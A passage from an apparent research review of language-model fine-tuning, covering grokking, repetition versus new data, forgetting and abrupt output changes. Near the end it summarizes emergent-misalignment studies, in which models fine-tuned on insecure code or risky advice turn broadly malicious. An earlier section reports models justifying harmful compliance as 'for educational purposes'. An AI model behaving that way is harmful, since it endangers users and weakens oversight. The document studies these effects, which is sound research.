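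The runs also seem to show a threshold in dataset size. On $(ab+cd)$ modulo 10, which has 10,000 possible inputs, none of five runs reached 70% with 1,000 training examples, three did with 2,000, and all five did with 4,000. But the runs with larger datasets also had more updates, which could explain part of the difference.

Changing only the number of processor threads, which changes the order of additions and therefore the rounding errors, reversed the outcome in 49 of 300 paired comparisons, although the overall success rate did not detectably change. A single fine-tuning run that groks, or fails to, is therefore weak evidence about the effect of its settings.

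The experiment also reveals little about established circuits. Before fine-tuning, the model scored at chance on standard benchmarks and wrote incoherent text, so it probably had few useful mechanisms to reorganize. Ootani checked the embeddings for the circular arrangement of numbers that accompanies the algorithm found by Nanda and colleagues, but it was absent. Ootani did not trace the full circuit the model used instead.

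### Late gains from a single problem

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, found a clearer gap between fitting the training data and later gains. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with reinforcement learning on a single math problem. Training accuracy levelled off near 100% before step 100, but the average score on six math benchmarks kept rising. It rose by 3.4 percentage points between steps 100 and 1,540 with one training problem, and by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000 (12,000 parameter updates) with another.

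Eventually the model's solutions to the training problem filled with meaningless text in several languages, but its solutions to test problems stayed readable and accurate.

The researchers distinguish this from grokking because weight decay made almost no difference. The best score on the 500-problem MATH500 benchmark was 71.8% without decay and 71.4% with it. That isn't decisive, because some small networks grok without decay. A stronger reason is that part of the late improvement depended on something specific to reinforcement learning, an entropy term that rewards varied output. The main training signal favors answers that earn more than the average for the same problem, so it becomes weak once nearly every answer is correct. Without the entropy term, scores improved little after step 150.

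Used alone, without any reward for correct answers, the entropy term raised the MATH500 score from 36.0% to 63.4% in 20 steps. The base model could already nearly solve one of the training problems, and some of the gains came from giving answers in the right format. It is therefore plausible that the model improved by reusing existing abilities. But Wang, Yang and colleagues did not examine any circuits, so a change in the model's internal mechanism remains possible.

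Training on 1,209 problems did not produce the late gain. Training accuracy had not levelled off after 2,000 steps, and test scores did not improve significantly after step 1,000. The smallest dataset produced the clearest delay in this experiment.

### Scores that fall and recover

Fine-tuning can also temporarily weaken abilities outside the training domain. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained base models on 20,480 mathematics problems with long written solutions. The main runs lasted eight epochs, or 640 updates. Scores on several tests of coding, science and instruction following first fell, then rose above those of the base model. Qwen3-14B's coding score went from 37.5% before training to 55.1% at the end, and its score on graduate-level science questions went from 44.1% to 63.3%.

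A researcher who stopped after one epoch could conclude that the training had harmed these abilities or barely helped them. But the recovery is not grokking in the strict sense, because mathematics scores were also still rising and Ren and colleagues attribute the early losses to too little training rather than to memorization.

The models' written answers fit this explanation. Responses became much longer early in training, often following unproductive approaches, and scores were generally lowest when responses were longest. As scores recovered, correct responses contained more checking, and responses later became shorter. Some early failures might also have come from responses that reached the 32,768-token limit before giving an answer. Ren and colleagues tracked backtracking and checking with simple text rules, so they don't know whether circuits changed during the dip, the recovery or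 at all.

Scores did not always recover with more training. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained little or got worse on every benchmark. Training on solutions of mixed quality produced little or no recovery even in larger models. When the researchers doubled the learning rate, kept it constant and trained for 16 epochs, scores fell again late in the run, including in mathematics.

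Safety did not recover either. The models became more likely to comply with harmful requests, often after justifying them with phrases such as "for educational purposes". Such justifications appeared in 67.3% of responses after training, compared with 6.3% for the base model. Because the same run can improve one ability late in training while weakening another, an average score is a poor guide to what has changed inside the model.

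### Memorized facts that need a new prompt

Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, separated memorizing a fact from learning to use it. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on invented facts in which a meaningless token stood for the relation, as in "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross". After 20 epochs, the model had memorized the facts but answered ordinary questions about them correctly only 36% of the time on average.

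The researchers then trained the model for one more epoch on 50 facts per relation, using one meaningful prompt such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" Average accuracy on differently worded prompts rose to 76%. The model had already seen all the facts in the first stage, so it was generalizing to new wordings rather than to unknown facts. The improvement came from new training examples that gave the token a meaning, not from longer training on the old ones.

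Repetition did help, but in a way that training accuracy did not show. The model had memorized all the facts about authors by epoch 6. Starting the second stage then led to 89% accuracy on new wordings. When the second stage started after epoch 20 instead, accuracy reached 98%, and the average probability of the right answer rose from 0.41 to 0.69.

Wu and colleagues found that the model's representations of the facts gradually formed clusters during memorization. In the second stage, the representations of the meaningless token moved closer to those of the meaningful prompts. The model may have kept its stored facts and learned a new way to retrieve them, which would count as reuse. However, similar representations do not show that the same components retrieve the fact in both cases. Twenty epochs on such a small dataset is also too short to rule out later grokking.

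### Circuit stability as a sign of grokking

*Understanding Knowledge Acquisition and Release in Language Models via Circuits*, presented at an ICLR 2026 workshop, tries to connect late generalization with circuits in a pretrained model. The paper hypothesizes that grokking occurs when a model's circuits become more stable across subtasks, and forgetting when they become less stable. It reports supporting evidence from Llama-3.2-1B on factual recall, logical and commonsense reasoning, and tests of bias. It also suggests that researchers could use stability to detect these transitions from the training set alone.

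When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on repeated patterns, stability across data samples also fell and recovered along with accuracy. The model had not fitted the task before the recovery, so this was not grokking. Rising stability can therefore accompany ordinary learning.

Stability alone doesn't show whether circuits have reorganized, so researchers would also have to compare the circuits before and after held-out accuracy rises, and check that training accuracy levelled off first.

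### A late gain, a late change of circuit, or both

| Study | Started from a pretrained language model | Fitted its training data first | Late gain on held-out questions | Internal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | Bridge entity in the middle layers |
| Ootani | Yes, a tiny one | Only just | Yes | Embeddings and outputs, no full circuit |
| Wang, Yang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
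| Ren and colleagues | Yes | Probably not | Yes, after a dip | None, only written responses |
| Wu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Only with new examples | Similarity of representations |
| Mousavi and colleagues, 100-epoch run | Yes | Yes, judging by the loss | No | None |

The experiment that trained a model on one problem is the best evidence that a pretrained model can improve long after it has fitted its training data. The benchmarks tested new problems, but the researchers also used them to select the best checkpoints, so the main reported scores may be slightly too high.

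The ten-epoch run by Mousavi and colleagues provides separate evidence of late circuit change. The circuit kept changing after average recall had levelled off, and the edges extracted at epoch 7, when recall was highest, worked less well at later checkpoints. This looks like continued reorganization, but it brought no general improvement.

Delayed generalization and circuit reorganization have occurred together in small networks trained from scratch, such as the one Nanda and colleagues analyzed. None of these fine-tuning studies shows both in an established language model, so the late gains in fine-tuned models are not yet evidence that long training reorganizes pretrained circuits.

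## Repeating a small dataset or adding new examples

Holding the number of training updates fixed separates the effect of dataset size from that of training duration. In one such comparison, several language models reasoned far better after repeating a small dataset than after seeing 51,200 examples once. On shorter business tasks, extra epochs did not reliably help. The content of the examples can also matter more than a thousandfold difference in their number.

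### The same 51,200 updates, divided differently

In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained three base models on reasoning traces, the long step-by-step solutions that a reasoning model writes before its answer. Their datasets had 200 to 51,200 traces of up to 10,000 tokens each, and every larger dataset contained all the smaller ones. They used a batch size of one, so 128 epochs on 400 traces took the same number of updates as one epoch on 51,200 traces.

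Each combination was a separate run from the base model with its own learning-rate schedule. The researchers chose each model's learning rate by testing the single pass over 51,200 examples, so any bias from that choice should favor that run.

They tested the models on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a 30-problem mathematics competition, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Olmo3-7B scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher after 128 epochs on 400 examples than after one epoch on 51,200. The table gives average accuracy for all three models and the share of training tokens that two of them predicted correctly.

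| Epochs | Unique examples | Olmo3-7B accuracy | Qwen3-8B accuracy | Qwen3-4B accuracy | Olmo3-7B training tokens | Qwen3-4B training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% | 75.7% | 76.6% |
| 2 | 25,600 | 22.6% | 18.9% | 16.2% | 78.8% | 81.5% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% | 25.4% | 21.8% | 84.1% | 88.5% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% | 92.2% | 96.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% | 98.0% | 99.9% |
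| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% | 100% | 100% |
| 64 | 800 | 38.9% | 34.4% | 18.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% | 100% | 100% |

Accuracy stopped rising about when the model had memorized its training tokens. Olmo3-7B's accuracy then stayed level, but Qwen3-4B's peaked at 8 epochs and had fallen by more than half by 128 epochs. This decline could come from too much repetition or from too few unique examples, because with a fixed budget, training for more epochs means using fewer unique examples.

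This is almost the reverse of grokking, because the gains ended when memorization was complete. Kopiczko and colleagues also used no weight decay. The result also doesn't fit a simple version of the critical dataset size from the grokking experiments, below which models memorize instead of generalizing, because Olmo3-7B completely memorized 400 examples and still did better on new problems.

The models trained on repeated data were overfitting by the usual measures. Their loss on held-out traces rose with the number of epochs, and they became more confident in predictions that differed from those traces. But they forgot less, as shown by Olmo3-7B's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which fell less after repeating 200 examples than after one pass over a larger dataset with the same number of updates.

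Traces with wrong answers were also useful for training. In another experiment, Kopiczko and colleagues sorted Qwen3-8B's solutions to mathematics problems by correctness and trained Olmo3-7B separately on 400 correct and 400 incorrect solutions for 16 epochs. Training on the incorrect solutions led to higher scores on GPQA (29.3% against 23.4%) and AIME 2024 (40.0% against 37.3%), but a slightly lower score on AIME 2025 (33.3% against 34.2%). The researchers suggest that incorrect solutions tend to come from harder problems, which may make them more useful to learn from.

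### A second comparison at 640 updates

Ren and colleagues found the same advantage with Qwen3-14B. One model trained for eight passes over about 2,500 mathematics solutions, and another trained for one pass over about 20,000. Both trained for 640 updates with a batch size of 32. The model that repeated its data scored 61.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 48.0% for the single-pass model, and 59.9% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 46.8%.

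Unique examples still had some value. The main run by Ren and colleagues also lasted 640 updates, but it made eight passes over all 20,000 solutions in batches of 256 and scored 66.0% on AIME 2024. Because its batches were larger, it processed eight times as many examples in total, so greater variety may not be the only reason it did better.

### Learning to finish an answer

Repetition helps a model solve new problems partly because the model learns to finish its answers. An unfinished answer counts as wrong, even if its reasoning is good. Olmo3-7B finished only 24% of its answers within the 30,000-token limit after one epoch, and about 89% after 32 epochs.

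Kopiczko and colleagues separated finishing from answering correctly in a GPQA evaluation of three Olmo3-7B models, all trained for 51,200 updates.

| Epochs | Unique examples | Answers finished | Correct among finished | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 30.8% | 43.0% | 13.3% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 61.6% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 98.6% | 40.6% | 40.0% |

Overall accuracy is the product of the two columns before it. Accuracy among finished answers barely changed, so nearly all of the gain appears to come from finishing more answers.

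That reading may be too simple, because the single-pass model probably finished the easier questions more often. A model that keeps the same accuracy while also finishing the harder ones may have improved at the science too. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would get about 25% right. If the single-pass model had guessed the 548 answers it left unfinished, it would have scored about 31% overall. By this rough estimate, finishing would explain about 17 of the 27 points gained, and better answers would explain the other ten or so. AIME would be a cleaner test because its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guesses would almost never be right, but the researchers give this breakdown only for GPQA.

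Models may also fail to finish an answer because they repeat themselves. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) reports that models trained on another model's reasoning often loop even when their teacher rarely does, and attributes this mainly to errors in learning. When the step that makes progress is hard to learn, the student gives more probability to an easy step that leads back to where it was. Repeating the training examples could correct such errors, but Kopiczko and colleagues did not separate answers that looped from answers that were just long.

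### Bringing out an ability or teaching a new one

Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that repetition brings out abilities the model already has. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (Sheikh, 2026) partially tests this by using LoRA to train Qwen3.5-9B-Base on one skill it had and one it lacked.

The base model could already solve 94.7% of the test problems in mathematics when made to reason first, but it otherwise reasoned in only 39% of its answers. Sheikh trained it for 140 updates in batches of 32, either on 579 of its own correct solutions, repeated about eight times each, or on 4,480 solutions used once. Both resulting models reasoned every time and solved about 95% of the problems. A single pass was enough to bring out this ability, perhaps because the model had written the solutions itself.

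The skill it lacked was multiplying five-digit numbers in base 7, where it solved only 0.2% of problems. The model that repeated its training solutions reached 37.9%, and the single-pass model reached 66.3%. Repetition therefore worked much less well than new examples when the model had to learn a procedure. This result fits the idea that repetition mainly brings out existing abilities, but it comes from one artificial task.

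In *Less Data, Faster Training*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation that doesn't depend on finishing or existing abilities. They studied small networks trained from scratch. A small random sample always has accidental imbalances, and repeating it reinforces them. This makes some layers grow faster, which speeds up learning in the others. One task was to multiply six particular inputs out of 20, each either +1 or −1. A network needed 1,500 steps to learn this with 16,384 examples, and more than 2,000 steps with all of the roughly one million possible combinations.

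Training on a small dataset with random labels gave a similar speedup, so the labels did not need to carry information about the task. Adjusting the initial size or learning rate of individual layers removed much of the difference between small and large datasets. A pretrained model's layers have already grown, so this explanation may not apply to fine-tuning.

None of these explanations requires a new circuit. A model could learn to end its answers, or to reason more often, by reusing mechanisms from pretraining. Kopiczko and colleagues measured no circuits, so their result neither shows reorganization nor rules it out. Comparing the circuits of their single-pass and 128-epoch models would be useful, because the number of updates could not explain any difference. Chen and colleagues found that circuits were more stable with more examples, but they probably did not hold the number of updates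 fixed.

### Equal updates can move the weights different distances

Sheikh's mathematics models performed about equally well until Sheikh continued training the same LoRA matrices for one epoch on everyday instructions. Afterward, the single-pass model still solved 94.8% of the problems, but the model trained on repeated solutions fell from 95.4% to 86.0%.

A third model, which had seen the same 579 problems equally often but with a new correct solution each time, still solved 95.0%. The fragility therefore came from repeating the same texts rather than from having few problems. In a harsher test with a higher learning rate, the model trained on repeated texts fell to 59.3%. Five updates of reasoning training closed 98% of the resulting gap with the single-pass model. As in the experiments of Jain and colleagues, further training had suppressed the ability without erasing it.

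Before this further training began, the weights of models trained on each solution about eight times had moved by 2.0–2.8% of their overall size, compared with at most 1.2% for single-pass models. Sheikh guesses that repeated texts produce similar gradients, which add up, while gradients from different texts partly cancel. The steady gradient and random noise in Luo and colleagues' grammar experiments differ in the same way. Two models with the same update budget can therefore end up at different distances from their pretrained weights.

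The larger movement may also explain part of the fragility. A small later update changes LoRA's correction $BA$ by approximately

$$\Delta(BA) \approx B\,\Delta A + \Delta B\,A.$$

Repetition made $B$ about twice as large as a single pass did. A later change in $A$ therefore had a larger effect, and the same further training moved the weights 1.6 times as far. When Sheikh merged the correction into the model and started a new correction, the ordinary instruction training did no damage. But this model still lost 9.4 points more than the single-pass model in the harsher test, so the size of $B$ can't be the whole explanation.

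### Extra epochs on business tasks

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, reached a much less favorable conclusion about repetition. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data from tasks at four companies, such as customer support and property leasing. Each run used 5,000 examples and lasted one, two, four or eight epochs.

Validation loss, the loss on held-out examples of the same task, reached its minimum by about the second epoch and then rose in every case. Task scores held steady or rose, but the researchers found no reliable benefit beyond about two epochs. Scores on IFEval, a benchmark of instruction following, fell in about half the cases. In the worst case, full fine-tuning on customer support lowered Qwen3-8B's IFEval score from 0.78 to 0.73 after two epochs and 0.34 after eight.

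Those runs don't separate the effects of repetition and duration, so O'Neill and colleagues also compared repeated and new examples at the same total number of examples processed. Training on 10,000 unique examples gave a lower validation loss than repeating 5,000 in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. Increasing the number of unique examples from 10,000 to 15,000 lowered the loss in all 18 comparisons, by 5.9% on average.

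Validation loss was misleading in the reasoning experiments, where it rose as accuracy improved. O'Neill and colleagues also scored the models on the tasks, but 50 test examples each are too few to show whether the new data improved the answers.

Repetition may not cause all of the loss in instruction following. In one eight-epoch run, the researchers kept the learning rate constant instead of lowering it over time. The validation loss barely changed (0.13 against 0.14), but the IFEval score was 0.15, compared with 0.39 under the usual schedule. Some of the damage therefore seems to come from keeping the learning rate high, though this is a single run.

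### Why the results disagree

Answer length probably explains much of the conflict. Average answer length in the business datasets ranged from about 130 to 3,000 tokens, while the reasoning traces could reach 10,000. If a model can already finish short answers after one epoch, it has little to gain from getting better at finishing them, which was the improvement that mattered most on GPQA.

The two studies also measured forgetting differently. Kopiczko and colleagues scored MMLU by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the answer options, so the model did not have to write a response. IFEval tests whether a written response follows the instructions. A model could keep its general knowledge but get worse at following instructions, so both findings could be right.

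Still, repetition can harm instruction following less than new data does. In the 640-update comparison by Ren and colleagues, IFEval accuracy was 64.2% for the base model, 63.4% after eight passes over the small dataset, and 59.8% after one pass over the large one.

Even within reasoning tasks, the effect of repetition depends on the form of the solutions. In *Zipping the Thought*, Matsutani, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) trained models on chains of arithmetic operations and tested them on longer chains. They compared 6,000 examples repeated for 64 epochs with 384,000 examples seen once. When solutions combined two operations in one step but still showed both, as in $s_2 = f_2(f_1(s_0))$, repeating the 6,000 examples was better than seeing them once, but new examples were better still. When solutions left out half of the operations, repetition lowered accuracy. The researchers suggest that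 models are more likely to memorize solutions with missing steps.

The useful number of epochs varies just as widely in other studies. In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026), ten epochs worked no better than five. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that models could repeat their fine-tuning data up to 64 times before overfitting. For code, *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) finds that three epochs can be too many when the goal is to solve each problem at least once in 100 attempts. On one benchmark, the share of problems solved this way was 0.884 after one or two epochs and 0.872 after three. Varied answers raise this score, so it may start to fall after fewer epochs than average accuracy does.

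### Facts the model knows and facts it does not

Two datasets of the same size can have very different effects on what a model already knows. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* tests this with questions such as "What is the capital of France?" The researchers counted a fact as known if Qwen2.5-1.5B answered correctly under every prompt they tried, and as unknown if it never did. They fine-tuned the model on 8,000 facts of each kind and tested it on known facts that were not in the training data.

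In the first one or two epochs, the model learned the question format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. It then began to learn the unknown facts, and held-out accuracy fell by about 15 points before levelling off once the model had learned them. When the researchers trained only on known facts, held-out accuracy stayed high throughout. Further training was therefore not enough to cause the drop, although the known-only dataset was also half the size.

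A second experiment kept the number of new facts the same and changed only the names in them. The researchers invented places and assigned each one to a real country. The places had either plausible names, such as "Bergadena", or random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts in both cases. Accuracy on held-out facts fell by 39 points with a million plausible names, but by no more than 4 points with random identifiers, whether there were a thousand facts or a million.

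With 10,000 facts, the loss grew as the names became more plausible, from 2.1 points for random identifiers to 3.8 and 7.2 points for two kinds of partly scrambled names and 10.3 points for plausible names. The loss was larger for names whose representations in the base model were more similar to those of real cities, so the researchers could have predicted the ranking before any fine-tuning.

They explain this by treating the model's factual memory as a single matrix. Let $k$ be the representation of a place and $u_y$ the output direction for country $y$. One update on a new fact changes the score of country $y$ for an old place by approximately

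$$\eta\,\big\langle u_y,\,u_{\text{new}}-\bar u\big\rangle\,\big\langle k_{\text{new}},\,k_{\text{old}}\big\rangle,$$

where $u_{\text{new}}$ is the direction of the new answer and $\bar u$ is the average direction of the model's current predictions. The last factor is the similarity between the two places. If a new place resembles Milan and the training data put it in Greece, the update also pushes Milan towards Greece. This similarity plays the same role as the kernel in the kernel regime.

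For $M$ new facts, the account predicts that interference grows with $M$ times the average squared similarity, so it depends on both the number of examples and their content. This prediction is only a rough guide. The average similarity between random identifiers and real cities was 0.45 at the model's last layer, which squares to about 0.2. A million such facts would give a total of about 200,000, while 10,000 plausible names would give at most 10,000, even if they were identical to real cities. Yet the plausible names did more damage, so raw similarity must overstate how much the identifiers interfere.

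Internal measurements support the distinction between learning a format and interfering with old facts. In both the random-identifier and name-like conditions, the middle-layer representations of held-out places drifted by about 5% in the first epoch, measured by the fall in cosine similarity. The drift then stayed at about that level for random identifiers but grew to about 11% for name-like places. These measurements do not show whether different components came to retrieve the old facts, which would be reorganization, or whether the same components retrieved them less accurately.

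### Freezing parts of the model

The researchers also froze parts of the model to see which layers learned the new facts. The table shows accuracy in the original experiment with known and unknown facts.

| Parameters trained | New facts | Known training facts | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| Output matrices of the MLP layers | 8.6% | 95.6% | 91.8% |
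| Input matrices of the MLP layers | 24.2% | 97.7% | 88.3% |
| All MLP matrices | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Whole model | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| Whole model, known facts only | Not in the data | 99.9% | 95.8% |

Training only the attention layers taught the model the question format but almost none of the new facts, and it kept nearly all of its old ones. Training only the MLP layers had almost the same effect as training the whole model. In general, the more new facts the model learned, the more old ones it lost. An exception was training only the attention layers' query matrices, which taught the model almost no new facts but still left held-out accuracy at 90.1%.

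Attention layers also seem able to store facts. In two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, training all the attention matrices no longer prevented forgetting, and getting the same protection required training just one type of attention matrix. Factual recall also improved in Mousavi and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, where the MLP layers stayed frozen.

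## Sudden changes in output without sudden changes in mechanism

A model's answers can change abruptly during fine-tuning while the underlying mechanism changes steadily. The abrupt change comes from the last stage of the computation, which converts logits into probabilities and probabilities into words. A jump in behavior is therefore weak evidence that a circuit has suddenly reorganized. The best candidates for a sudden internal change come from models fine-tuned on narrow harmful data, but an attempt to reproduce the clearest case found no link between the internal signal and the change in behavior.

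### How a steady rise becomes a jump

Suppose a model has to choose between two answers, A and B, and let $g$ be the logit of B minus the logit of A. If no other answer is possible, the probability of B is

$$p_B = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}.$$

Suppose fine-tuning raises $g$ by 0.5 per step, from −4 to 4. The last column of the table gives the chance of getting ten tokens in a row right if every token has this gap, B is always the right choice, and the choices are independent.

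| Step | Logit gap | Probability of B | Most probable answer | Ten tokens all right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0.02 | A | about 0% |
| 4 | −2 | 0.12 | A | about 0% |
| 8 | 0 | 0.50 | Tie | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.73 | B | 4% |
| 12 | 2 | 0.88 | B | 28% |
| 14 | 3 | 0.95 | B | 62% |
| 16 | 4 | 0.98 | B | 83% |

The probability of B rises from 0.02 to 0.98 while the model's internals change at a constant rate. 79% of that rise happens in the eight steps between gaps of −2 and 2. The steps just before and just after a gap of zero each add 0.12, about 11 times as much as the first step.

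Greedy decoding, which always outputs the most probable token, makes the change even sharper. The model answers A until the gap reaches zero and B from then on. Averaging over many test questions smooths out the change if the answers flip at different times, but the average jumps if they flip together.

Pass-or-fail scoring has a similar effect on long answers. If one wrong token makes the whole answer count as wrong, the score stays near zero while accuracy on each token rises from 2% to 50%, then climbs to 83% in the second half of the run. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument in 2023 about abilities that seem to appear suddenly in larger models. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* summarizes their critique and tries to avoid the problem with continuous measures, such as average word length and counts of correct words in the generated text.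 But a word is correct only if all its characters are, so steady progress on characters could still make correct words appear suddenly.

The same distortion can affect circuit measurements. Suppose that patching one edge always raises the logit gap by 1. The patch then raises the probability of B by 0.03 at a gap of −4 and by 0.23 at a gap of 0. Scoring edges by probability would make this edge look eight times as important at a gap of 0, although its effect on the logit gap is the same. Scoring by logit difference, as the IOI studies do, avoids this.

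A smoothly rising logit gap doesn't prove that the mechanism stayed the same. Many components contribute to the gap, so new heads can take over from old ones without a sudden change in the total.

### A leap within one update

Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026), in *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, looked for jumps by measuring a model after every update. They fine-tuned all the parameters of SmolLM-360M, a small open model, for 50 steps at a learning rate of 0.00002. Each step used one of ten sentences whose correct last word has a close rival (for example, "longing" and "yearning"). At step 9, the probability of "longing" rose from 0.5 to 0.95 in a single update.

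Their explanation resembles the worked example. The embeddings of the two words point in similar directions (cosine similarity 0.85), so training separates their logits slowly. The probability barely moves until the gap reaches the steep part of the curve. They report that the gap between the two words changed by only 0.009 at the jump and conclude that the transition exists only in the conversion from logits to probabilities.

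The reported numbers don't support that conclusion. The curve's slope is never more than 1/4, so a change of 0.009 in a logit gap can move a probability by only about 0.002. Going from 0.5 to 0.95 requires the log-odds of the right word against all other words to rise by

$$\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} - \ln\frac{0.5}{0.5} \approx 2.9,$$

which would take about six steps in the worked example. The figure of 0.009 misses this because it covers only one rival word, and because Prakash and Dontabhaktuni calculated it after rescaling every embedding to length one. The model's actual logits must have changed a lot in that update.

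A large update can change a model's output suddenly without changing its mechanism, and the effect of the learning rate suggests that this happened here. For a sentence ending in "purpose", Prakash and Dontabhaktuni found that the output changed gradually at a learning rate of 0.00002 and sharply at 0.00003. But they did not trace any circuits, so they can't tell whether the components behind the answer changed.

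There is good evidence that a sudden rearrangement of the word embeddings did not cause the jumps. In SmolLM-360M, the similarity between rival words changed by less than 0.0002 over the whole run. Jumps also occurred in Pythia-70M under LoRA, which left the embeddings frozen. LoRA still trained the attention layers, though, so this doesn't rule out a sudden change in those layers.

Other comparisons with LoRA are harder to interpret. At the same learning rate, LoRA removed every jump in SmolLM-360M, but Prakash and Dontabhaktuni estimate that it needs a learning rate about 35 times as high to flip the same answers in that model. The jumps may have disappeared just because training was slower. In Llama-3.2-1B, all ten jumps remained under LoRA, and Prakash and Dontabhaktuni have no explanation for this.

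Their threshold for a sharp change is also low. They divide the largest change in one step by the average change per step, and treat ratios above 5 as sharp. If the gap in the worked example kept rising at the same steady pace for 50 steps, its ratio would be 6.2. The ratio for "longing" was much higher, at 33.7. However, they calculated it from a score that reduces the right word's lead according to its similarity to the rival. By their formula, the score for "longing" could not exceed about 0.32 at a probability of 0.95, yet they report 0.95, so the size of the jump is uncertain.

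### Hidden states that run ahead of the output

Behavior can also change later than the mechanism. The matrix that converts the residual stream into logits, called the readout, has to learn too. If $h$ is the final hidden state and $w$ is the readout's row for a token, the token's logit is $h \cdot w$. Between two checkpoints it changes by

$$\Delta(h\cdot w) = \Delta h\cdot w + h\cdot\Delta w + \Delta h\cdot\Delta w.$$

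A logit can therefore rise because the hidden state improved, because the readout did, or because both changed together.

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, separated these causes during pretraining. By step 512, a linear probe on Pythia-6.9B's hidden states could classify subjects as singular or plural almost perfectly, but the model's own choice between verb forms was still at chance. Probes given only the prompt's tokens also stayed near chance, so the hidden-state result wasn't just due to recognizing particular words. The readout reorganized most between steps 512 and 1,600, about 0.4–1.1% of the way through pretraining.

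The researchers also combined hidden states with readouts from other checkpoints. In Pythia-1B, using the readout from step 1,000 on hidden states from step 256 lowered the next-token loss by 1.50, which makes the right token about 4.5 times as probable on average ($e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$). This result held after they rotated the two readouts into alignment. On subject-verb agreement, the final readout raised accuracy from 80% to 92.5%, but accuracy fell to 56.6% after alignment.

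To test why the output lagged behind the probe, He, Shen and colleagues trained three 31-million-parameter models that differed only in the readout's learning rate. The lag was larger when the readout learned more slowly. The output caught up with the probe by step 2,048 in the model with the slowest readout and by step 1,024 in the other two. They trained only one model at each learning rate.

Dating a circuit by the model's answers can therefore place its formation too late. In grokking, for example, Nanda and colleagues found the circuit forming before the answers suddenly improved. The readout lag should matter less in fine-tuning, because pretraining has already trained the readout. Later in pretraining, each checkpoint's hidden states worked best with the readout from that checkpoint or a neighboring one. The lag could return if developers add new tokens, whose readout rows start untrained.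 Early success with a probe doesn't prove that a working circuit exists.

### Abrupt turns in emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is the tendency of some models to become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025, after GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. Later that year, Turner, Soligo and colleagues reported a sharp transition inside a model during this kind of training. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce that transition.

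The main measure follows the direction of a rank-1 LoRA, in which $A$ and $B$ are each a single vector. If $v_t$ is one of these vectors at step $t$, the measure is

$$c_t = \cos\big(v_{t+5}-v_t,\; v_{t-5}-v_t\big).$$

It is −1 when the vector moves in a straight line and +1 when it turns back on itself. A second measure is the size of the gradient.

The softmax can distort the gradient but not the vector's direction. In the worked example, the derivative of the loss with respect to the gap has size $1-p_B$ when B is the correct answer, so it falls from 0.98 to 0.02, mostly within the same eight steps. The vector never passes through the softmax, but the cosine can jump for a different reason, which is that it ignores distance. Suppose the vector advances by $a$ every five steps, and noise puts the middle point a distance $b$ off the line between its neighbors. Then

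$$c_t = \frac{b^2-a^2}{b^2+a^2}.$$

With $a = 3b$ this is −0.8, and with $a = b/3$ it is +0.8. The measure would show a sharp turn when learning had only slowed, making the noise more visible. Rao and colleagues ignored very small movements to limit this problem, but a distance cutoff doesn't remove it completely.

In one experiment, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct was fine-tuned on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again, for about 700 steps each. The direction measure spiked near step 200 of the first phase. The spike did not recur in the later phases and did not correspond to the rate of harmful answers. In a run with larger adapters, the gradient also spiked near step 200. If both runs used the same data order, an unusual batch could explain both spikes.

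The behavioral measure could turn a gradual decline in scores into a sudden rise in misaligned answers, because it counted an answer as misaligned only if another model scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The models seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples and then to resist the second round of risky ones. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched their lengths, the models became misaligned again. Rao and colleagues tested only one base model, so a transition could still exist in others.

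### Late onset and gradual change

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) provides the best evidence that misalignment comes late. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code for about 40 steps and tested each one at about eight checkpoints. Seven runs across five models became misaligned. On average, these models had learned 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared.

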